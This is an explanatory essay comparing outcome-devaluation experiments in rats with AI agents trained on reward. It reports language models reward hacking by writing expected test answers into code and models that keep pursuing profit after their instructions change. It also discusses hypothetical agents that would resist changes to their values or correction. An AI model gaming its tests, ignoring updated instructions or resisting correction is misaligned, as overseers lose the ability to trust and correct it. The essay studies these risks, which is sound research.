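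### Byrnes's two routes

In the 2024 essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also doubts that these categories are useful. Byrnes objects that "model-based" covers two very different things: what an animal has learned about the world, and innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to bodily needs. Byrnes also thinks the terms separate plans from habits too sharply, since the same parts of the brain represent the thought of an action whether or not the animal is thinking about its consequences.

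Byrnes proposes two ways a change of need can alter behaviour. In the first, the brain learns to predict how good a thought or plan will be. Feelings of hunger or thirst are among the inputs to this prediction, but they affect it only if the animal has experienced the reward in that state.

In the second route, the brain predicts a specific bodily event, such as a salty taste or nausea, and passes this prediction to the innate circuits, which respond according to present need. When the rat becomes short of salt, the prediction of salt stays the same but the innate response to it changes, so the rat can approach the salt lever without learning anything new.

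The rat's brain therefore has the information it needs to recognize that sugar water is worth more when it is thirsty, but in separate places. The learned part predicts the drink, and the innate part registers the thirst. Byrnes suggests that predictions of specific bodily events fade quickly when a reward is several seconds or steps away, while the general prediction of value extends much further. If so, a rat at the lever relies mostly on learned value. Closer to the food, the innate circuits can also respond, which would explain why the last action in a sequence changes first.

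In January 2026, Byrnes added that the original account was too simple, at least for people. Once Dickinson had gagged on watermelon, even the thought of eating it later would probably have made him feel sick. A specific bodily prediction can therefore arise in more situations than the original account allowed. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several predictors of nausea, some of which respond only to real tastes and smells and can train others that respond to imagined ones.

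This explanation covers the salt, magazine and lever results with one principle, but much of it was developed after the experiments. Byrnes acknowledges that the difference between salt and sugar might matter as well as the delay. Even the salt result might depend on experience, if the rats had sometimes been slightly short of salt and tasted a little in their food. Varying the delay and the type of reward independently could separate their effects. If the delay is responsible, rats newly short of salt should be slower to approach a signal that comes long before the salt, and a signal that comes immediately before sugar water should attract thirsty rats without special experience.

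Byrnes and Dayan both combine a learned value with an innate response to need. They differ from Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 account in how they explain why a rat keeps pressing the lever after its need has been satisfied. Byrnes, like Dickinson and Balleine, thinks the rat is acting on a learned value that does not yet reflect its new state.

### Where the reward function comes from

Rigoli points out that theories of decision-making usually assume that evolution supplies the reward function. Animals do seem to be born with a tendency to value food and avoid pain, but Rigoli argues that they also learn in which states a food is worth having and can come to value things that were originally neutral.

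Rigoli describes an experiment in which John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual signal came before sugar solution, then paired the sugar with illness. The rats no longer wanted the sugar, but they pressed a lever that produced only the signal, so the signal had apparently become rewarding in itself.

Suppose that in the worked example each pellet arrives with a click that the rat has come to value at 5. Once the rat has learned, by eating pellets while full, that they are worth 1, a planner would value a press at 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3, which still exceeds the cost of 2. The rat would keep pressing for the click, and giving it more pellets without the click would not change this. An experimenter might mistake the result for a habit. In the incentive learning experiments, tasting the food reduced pressing, so the rats cannot have been working mainly for such signals.

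Values can become even more detached from the original reward. Rigoli describes a study by Rescorla in which animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone. Their response to the tone had apparently become independent of the food's value.

People can also assign value to an outcome because someone tells them it is the goal. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to learn which key to press for each picture. Instead of points, a correct answer produced an abstract image that the instructions had labelled the goal. People learned from these images, but less well than from points, and did worse when a block of trials used more goal images.

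In a second experiment, 51 people learned better when a simple rule, such as "all the goal images are purple", distinguished goals from other images. Both versions showed each goal equally often, so familiarity does not explain the difference. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a goal in working memory, then store a simpler rule for recognising success and apply it automatically. They did not test what happens if the goal changes after a person has stored the rule.

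## What does the mismatch imply for agents whose goals are learned from reward?

Developers train many AI systems with reward, so these systems might also keep pursuing outcomes that are no longer worth having. However, "reward" in the rat experiments means food or drink, while in reinforcement learning it means a number that the reward function produces and the training algorithm uses to adjust the system. The system may never observe this number.

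The argument from rats to artificial agents has four steps:

1. Reward during training shapes what the agent values.
2. The agent then acts on those values, without consulting the reward function.
3. The developers change the reward function, or come to need something different.
4. The agent carries on as before until new training or information changes its values.

The rats show that an agent can act on a learned value after its circumstances have changed, even when it knows what its action produces. Rats that ate pellets while full pressed less without any further practice at the lever, so a new value can be enough to change the behaviour.

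Reward might give an AI system only habits, without any outcome values. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known program that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. It may have had a habit of running right, or it may have valued reaching the right-hand end. Either would make it run past a coin in a new place, so the mistake alone does not show which it had learned.

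Rats and artificial agents also face different kinds of change. When a rat becomes full, its reward function stays the same. Pellets were always going to be worth less to it in that state, but it had never learned this. Developers who rewrite an agent's reward function change the function itself. If they only change their minds about what they want, the function stays the same and the agent has no internal signal that anything has changed.

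### Byrnes on the salt-starved rats

Byrnes first drew a lesson for AI from Robinson and Berridge's rats, which did adjust at once, approaching the salt lever as soon as they needed salt. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) treats this result as a success at something AI developers find difficult. Developers have to choose a good goal for a system (outer alignment) and make sure the system actually pursues it (inner alignment). In Byrnes's description, the genome was "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they are short of it. The rats had this goal before they had ever been short of salt.

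Many reinforcement learning programs could not have done this, because a program that learns about its reward function only from past rewards has no basis for predicting that salt will be good in a state it has never been in. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, can apply the true scoring rule to any position it simulates. If someone changed the rule for winning, AlphaZero could use the new rule whenever its search reached the end of a game, although its learned evaluations of earlier positions would be out of date. MuZero would keep predicting results under the old rule until it had trained on games scored under the new one.

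Byrnes doubted that a brain could calculate rewards for imagined situations as AlphaZero does, because the brain's reward function depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and many other inputs that a rat cannot simulate. Byrnes suggested instead that innate circuits detect when the rat is thinking about salt, and reward the thought if the rat needs salt. An AI system might have a similar module that learns to recognise what the system is thinking about and rewards it for thinking about the right things. Byrnes found the idea interesting but did not know whether developers should adopt it.

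In 2022 Byrnes published a list of corrections to the 2020 post, which had described the rats as carrying out a plan to get salt. The lever did nothing, so nibbling it was pointless. Byrnes also noted that the incentive learning experiments seemed to contradict the salt result. By 2024 Byrnes had marked the post as deprecated, saying it had "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions", and referred readers to *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*.

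The newer essay is about brains, although Byrnes's stated reason for studying motivation is the control of future AI. Byrnes ranks devaluation experiments fairly low as a way of learning how brains work, because several explanations usually fit the same result. Byrnes also holds that an animal finds a plan motivating if the plan resembles things that were motivating before, and that much depends on what the animal treats as similar. An AI system trained on reward faces the same problem in situations that its training did not cover.

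Together, the salt and incentive learning results support a more limited lesson than Byrnes drew in 2020. A built-in rule can control behaviour in a new situation, but perhaps only when the outcome is close. A developer who built a stopping rule into an AI system could not assume that the rule would also control the system's longer plans.

### What evolution gave the rats

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected to the 2020 post in a comment. Evolution selected rats for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an animal's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yudkowsky pointed out that rats have no concept of this. They have complicated machinery that makes certain imagined states attractive, including some that the rat has never experienced but that resemble states its ancestors experienced. Yudkowsky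 thought that people underestimate this complexity because they have similar machinery, so seeking salt when you need it seems to them like a simple goal.

Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky was comparing evolution to a training algorithm that adjusts an entire network, while he himself was comparing the genome to code that a programmer writes to run alongside a learning algorithm and reward it as it learns. In Byrnes's comparison, the genome can sensibly be described as aiming at salt, because it builds circuits that reward rats for seeking salt.

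The incentive learning experiments fit Byrnes's comparison better, since a rat learns what pellets are worth within its own lifetime. They do not test Yudkowsky's point about the gap between an animal's innate motives and its genetic fitness. That gap is also a different kind of mismatch. The value a fed rat gives to pellets was correct when the rat learned it, and became wrong when the rat was no longer hungry. If training gives an AI system a motive that only resembles what its developers wanted, the motive is wrong from the start, and the developers may discover this only when circumstances change.

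Current language models are closer to Yudkowsky's comparison in one respect, because their training adjusts the whole network. Byrnes was thinking of a future brain-like system, and said its learning algorithm would probably not look much like a deep neural network trained in the usual way.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward itself?

AI safety researcher Alex Turner used the same fact about evolution to make a broader argument. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a very capable agent trained on reward need not try to get as much reward as possible, though many people expected it would. Evolution selected animals for fitness without making them aim at fitness, so selecting agents for high reward need not make them aim at reward. Training also favours whatever goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red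 object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal.

In Turner's account, reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to think of the nearby pizza shop on a similar evening. Reward strengthens thoughts about reward itself mainly in people who were already having them. Similarly, a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin should come to care about rubbish and bins, even if it knows that its trainer gives the reward by pressing a button.

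Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs depend on conditions that do not hold in the real world. A person who learned under those conditions would eventually take account of every source of reward, and so would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. An agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A later note limits Turner's essay to model-free methods that directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act.

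The behavior of fed rats does not show whether Turner is right. They work for pellets that would now bring them little reward, which could mean that they value pellets themselves, or that they care only about reward and believe pellets are as rewarding as ever. Re-exposure does not settle the question either, because eating pellets while full could reduce pressing by making the rat value pellets less or by correcting its belief about how much reward they bring.

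By 2025, language models were often finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing code that contained a test's expected answers instead of calculating them. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that all the models they tested did so in most of eight settings, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning made this behavior substantially more common. Some readers thought this proved Turner wrong. Turner answered that the models were finding unintended ways to complete their tasks, which is different from trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. Other researchers doubt that the difference matters much once a system is in use, when there may be no reward number to tamper with.

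Turner has, however, given up one of the original arguments from 2022, that an agent would come to value other things before it knew anything about reward. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers it more likely that an AI system will pursue reward itself, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce such a system spontaneously.

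*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the possibility more seriously. It argues that training may strengthen a general aim such as scoring well more often than a motive that helps with only a few tasks, because the general aim applies to every task. Such an aim also requires less reasoning than a plan to score well now in order to gain power later. The agent might want a high reward for the whole task, credit for a single action, or to be the system that developers choose to deploy. The essay acknowledges that a mixture of narrower motives could score just as well in training, so a high score does not show which motives an agent has.

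Højmark and colleagues have since found evidence that training can make models more sensitive to what they think earns reward. They took OpenAI models that had no safety training and changed the models' beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. A model from late in training broke a promise in 87 percent of tests if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but in only 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a model from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking is broader than Turner's because it includes a model that seeks a high score as a means to some other goal.

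### How different agents would respond to a change

A reward-seeker would react to a change of reward very differently from a fed rat. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that developers might redirect such an agent with very little training, because it mainly needs to update its beliefs about what earns reward. If it trusted its developers, describing the new reward in its instructions might be enough. The table compares this with the other possibilities, assuming each agent has only one kind of motive.

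| What training has produced | Response to being told that an outcome is no longer wanted | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Carries on | New training on the action |
| A learned value for the outcome | Carries on unless the information changes that value | New training or information that changes the value |
| A desire for reward | Stops if it believes the outcome no longer earns reward | Believable information about reward |
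| A desire to do what the developers want | Stops if it believes them | Believable information about what they want |

An agent that stops as soon as its developers ask may share their aims, or it may only want a good score. Højmark and colleagues point out that these two kinds of agent behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Stopping at once is evidence that the agent isn't acting on an out-of-date value, but it doesn't show that the agent has the right goal.

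Redwood Research also proposes satiating reward-seekers by giving them most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* notes that developers would need few resources to satisfy an AI system that wanted a high score from a grader. Balleine's rats kept working for pellets even when they had plenty of food, which is a reason for caution. Satiation would work only if an AI system's motive weakened once it had enough, and developers would have to test whether it did.

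### What a language model can learn without tasting

When the lever delivered food again, Balleine's fed rats stopped pressing after a few trials. A language model with fixed weights lacks this safeguard because it has no bodily need, and reaching an outcome again does not change the values stored in its weights. Without new information, an out-of-date value could last much longer in such a model than in a rat. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between agents whose training ends before they are used and agents that keep learning as they act, as humans do.

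But a developer can tell a language model that an outcome is no longer wanted. In this respect, the model is more like the people in Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' experiment, most of whom adjusted after the researchers told them that one of their rewards would now reduce their pay.

Information in a model's context can still fail to change what the model does. The model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues used extra training to give models new beliefs about the grader because they expected the models to doubt such claims in a prompt, or to treat them as a test. A model may also accept a belief without acting on it. In the researchers' early experiments, models reliably stated the new belief when asked, but often failed to use it in later tasks.

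This loosely resembles Byrnes's explanation of the thirsty rats, but that explanation depends on a division between learned and innate parts of the brain, and a language model has no innate drives. A model might also fail to recall a belief during a task, or recall it and still act on an old value. Developers would need to know which happened, since a reminder might help only in the first case.

Rats that had eaten pellets both when hungry and when full could adjust as soon as their hunger changed. As a precaution, developers could likewise train an agent both in situations where its usual outcome is wanted and in situations where it is not. This might keep the agent from acting on an out-of-date value, although the rat experiments don't show how well such training would carry over to unfamiliar situations. It would do less to prevent reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker could learn to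 score well in both kinds of situation.

Redwood Research expects future AI systems to keep learning from their interactions after training, perhaps through shared notes or memory. That would give them more chances to correct an out-of-date value, as rats do when they taste food again. Redwood Research worries that this learning could also lead one copy of a system to adopt a harmful long-term goal and pass it on to others.

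### When persistence is harmful and when it protects

A learned goal is harmful when it persists after it has stopped serving its purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. Suppose a shop trains an ordering system by rewarding it for full shelves, because full shelves bring in sales. If the shop is about to close, its owner no longer wants new stock, but a system that has learned to value full shelves will keep ordering it. The owner may not notice the problem beforehand, because full shelves and good sales have always gone together.

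Persistence can be protective when the reward signal is faulty. Turner imagines that the rubbish-collecting robot gets a chance to press its own reward button. The robot can predict that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press again and less inclined to collect rubbish. Since its goal is to collect rubbish, it doesn't press the button.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes the danger of an agent without this kind of resistance. In the brain-like AI Byrnes has in mind, learning keeps adjusting the agent's desires to match the reward function more closely, until they match its errors too. If human approval counts as reward, the agent may force people to approve of it. An agent whose desires stopped adjusting earlier might avoid this, but it would also keep any mistaken desires it had learned.

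There is little evidence that rats protect their learned values from change. A fed rat keeps its old value for pellets because it has not eaten any while full, and there is no sign that it avoids them to preserve that value. When researchers used drugs to alter rats' reactions to food, the values changed accordingly.

Turner's robot would have to understand how its values might change and act to prevent it, which goes well beyond anything the rats did. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, as saying that the robot would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it did not endorse. Such an agent would also be harder to correct, because it could resist a developer trying to fix a real mistake as well as someone trying to corrupt it.

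## Do artificial agents keep pursuing outcomes that have lost their value?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a trained AI agent through the full devaluation procedure that psychologists use with rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a design for one in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but they have not run it. They propose it as a way to study compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite unwanted consequences.

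In one design, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. The experimenters train two identical copies of the agent, one briefly and one at length. They then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by adding a separate phase in which the outcome no longer earns any reward. Finally, they give both copies an extinction test.

The proposal builds on an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. When the researchers announced that certain outcomes had lost their value, the patients were more likely than healthy people to keep working for them.

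One explanation for why people keep pursuing an outcome that has lost its value is excess habit, in which repetition makes the link from cue to response so strong that it overrides their goals. The other is weak goal-directed control, in which they have not learned well what each response earns. De Wit and colleagues repeatedly failed to create habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and they favour the second explanation.

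Experimenters could test these explanations in an artificial agent by silencing the pathway in its network that links cues directly to responses. If a habit is overriding the agent's goals, the agent should stop responding for the worthless outcome, much as damage to the infralimbic cortex makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. If goal-directed control is weak, silencing the pathway should not help, because the agent has no good record of outcomes to guide its responses.

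Schulz and Scheuber do not consider what happens when a value is out of date. The last row of the table adds a prediction for this case, based on the rat experiments.

| Why the agent keeps responding | When it does so | Does it know what each response earns? | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Yes | Stops |
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief or long training | Poorly | Continues |
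| Out-of-date value | After brief or long training | Yes | Continues |

Experimenters could check directly for an out-of-date value by giving some copies of the agent the outcome at its new value before the test, with no cues to respond to, which would be equivalent to re-exposure. This matters most when experimenters change the reward without signaling the change, because even a perfectly goal-directed agent cannot learn that an outcome has become worthless until it encounters that outcome again.

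### What a language model has read about habits

Unlike rats, language models learn from text that includes descriptions of habits. A model might keep responding for a worthless outcome after long training because the psychology texts it learned from describe people doing so, which makes its behavior harder to interpret.

An earlier study found that GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. To demonstrate the problem, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would answer after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4's answers could not show whether it was in an anxious state or was continuing the text in the expected way.

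One suggested control is to compare the trained agent with an untrained copy that only reads a description of the training. If the copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the trained agent's behaviour is not good evidence that training created a habit. If the copy stops, the experimenters still have to check that it can use such descriptions in other tasks.

Silencing a pathway avoids the problem, because the agent reads the same words before and after. But experimenters can do this only if they can tell the habit pathway apart from the rest of the network, and in most language models nobody knows whether such a pathway exists.

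*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent with separate parts for habits and planning, built to simulate people's daily lives. One part retrieves habits that suit the situation, another predicts the consequences of possible actions and scores them, and a third weighs the two. Switching off the habits would be easy, but the researchers drew them from a collection of 571 everyday habits. Because the agent did not acquire its habits through reward, experiments on it could not show whether reward training produces habits.

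Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Only two changed a language model purely through the consequences of its own actions, and one of those was their own.

### Devaluing a goal for a trained agent

The closest experiment on trained agents is in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022). The team improved a test that one of its members, Harm van Seijen, had developed with colleagues in 2020, based on experiments with people and rodents. An agent could reach two goals, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. Once the agent had learned to head for the better goal from most places, the researchers cut that goal's reward from 4 to 1. They then trained the agent only in a small area around this goal. The agent could not leave that area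 without ending the attempt.

The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would head for the other goal from places it had not visited since the change. The extra training resembled re-exposure because the agent encountered the goal at its new value without practising the rest of the route. Unlike a re-exposed rat, the agent still had to take the last few steps to the goal.

In a simple grid, an agent that only stored values for its actions kept heading for the devalued goal. This is a habit in the reinforcement-learning sense, because nothing that happened near the goal could change the values stored for distant places.

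Only some of the agents that planned did better. A planner that recalculated values at random locations across the grid switched to the other goal. Two other planners mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal. One recalculated only the value of its current location, and the other made predictions that assumed it would keep behaving as before.

The researchers also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that use neural networks to learn how their surroundings work. Each controlled a simulated arm in a task with two targets, and neither adapted to the change in reward. Both systems keep a store of past experience and learn from it repeatedly. When the store still contained experience from before the change, DreamerV2 predicted too high a reward for the devalued target, even after training with the new reward.

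This is the clearest case of an out-of-date value in an artificial agent. Most fed rats persisted because they had not experienced the reward's new value, whereas DreamerV2 had. It is more like the overtrained rats in the 1995 study, which had eaten so many pellets while hungry that eating a few while full made little difference.

When the researchers replaced all its stored experience with random attempts made after the change, DreamerV2 correctly predicted the lower reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere. It then failed because it could no longer find a better reward, not because of habit or an out-of-date value. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the agent discards old experience only from the area around the change.

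Wan and colleagues did not compare brief with long training, so their experiment cannot show whether further training turns a planned action into a habit.

### Collecting more keys than there are chests

The reward never changed in the best-known example of an agent that keeps pursuing something after it stops being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Collecting a key earned no reward by itself.

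During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

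An agent that valued keys for their own sake would have earned high rewards in training, so training would not have corrected it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point with its own mazes. It is hard to tell whether an agent values keys or only chests in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, but when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them.

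The surplus keys resemble pellets offered to a fed rat. The agent may have learned the value of keys when they were scarce and still acted on that value when they were plentiful. Or it may have learned to move towards any key it could see, without assigning keys a value. Langosco and colleagues did not retest the agent after giving it experience of surplus keys, so the experiment does not establish either a habit or an out-of-date value.

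Better evidence comes from the game in which an agent had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor was not following the critic's estimate, so running right looks more like a habit than an attempt to reach a valued place.

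When the researchers put the coin in a random position in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go to it. This supports training agents, as a precaution, in some situations where their usual behaviour earns no reward.

### A language model and a useless key

Keys can also distract language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

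The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Seventy-five percent of its moves off the shortest route took it towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. It nevertheless reached the goal 98.9 percent of the time.

In another map, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key present and 75.5 percent without it. The key clearly affected which route the model chose, although taking the route with the key was not a mistake in itself.

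This behavior differs from both a habit and an outdated value in the sense of the rat experiments, because the researchers did not train the model to collect keys and the key never had any value to lose during a run. They suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. The association might have come from situations in which keys were useful, but nobody has traced it to any particular training.

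### Staying with a goal after a better one appears

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in a game where a goal could become less worthwhile partway through. Each player filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. In every round, the game offered a different amount of each, and the player chose one to add to the net. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched kinds lost everything already in it.

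Suppose a net holds 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs. If the offer of crabs falls to 1 a round while the offer of fish rises to 8, filling the net would take 13 more rounds with crabs but only 5 with fish, even starting from empty. The player should switch, despite losing the 20 crabs. If the net already contained 30 crabs, the player should stay, because filling it would take only 3 more rounds.

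Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 40 times and calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This score is ideally 0, and a positive score means the player tended to persist too long.

| Player | Persistence score | Average number of nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
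| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |

People persisted too long, and so did most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs and switched only once in each of the other 10, which was too rarely for the researchers to calculate a score for it. The order of the offers changed from round to round, so it was not just choosing whichever came first.

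An outdated value is an unlikely explanation, because the models could see the current offers in every round and didn't have to remember what each choice was worth. The game also doesn't test for habit, because the researchers didn't first train the models to make one choice and then devalue it. Players may have been reluctant to lose what was already in the net, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy.

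Repetition may have contributed in Claude's case. The prompt listed all of the model's previous choices, and a long list of the same choice could have made it more likely to repeat that choice. Removing the list but still showing the contents of the net would help distinguish this effect from a reluctance to lose progress.

### When the instructions change

Two further experiments made a goal obsolete by changing the model's task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The researchers told some models to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned and sell its most polluting shares. Once the fund was large enough, further profit no longer served the model's purpose, much as more pellets are of no use to a rat that is full.

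All four models tested strayed further from their main goal after spending longer on the temporary one. This resembles overtraining, but it happened within a single conversation, without changing the models' weights. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the models became more likely to continue existing patterns as the conversation grew longer. That would make the behaviour similar to a habit, although reward did not produce it.

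Newer models did better in a similar test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers then made the task harder by having an older model, GPT-4o mini, manage the fund first. Most of the newer models that took over recognised the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell shares that the older model had bought for the previous goal. Neither a tendency to keep valuing the previous goal nor a habit of buying for it explains this well, because either should have led the models to keep buying those shares.

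In their most direct test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions instead, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

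The models that carried on may have missed the new instructions, or detected them and continued the earlier pattern anyway. Pointing out the change would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model following an out-of-date goal should then switch, while one merely repeating itself might continue.
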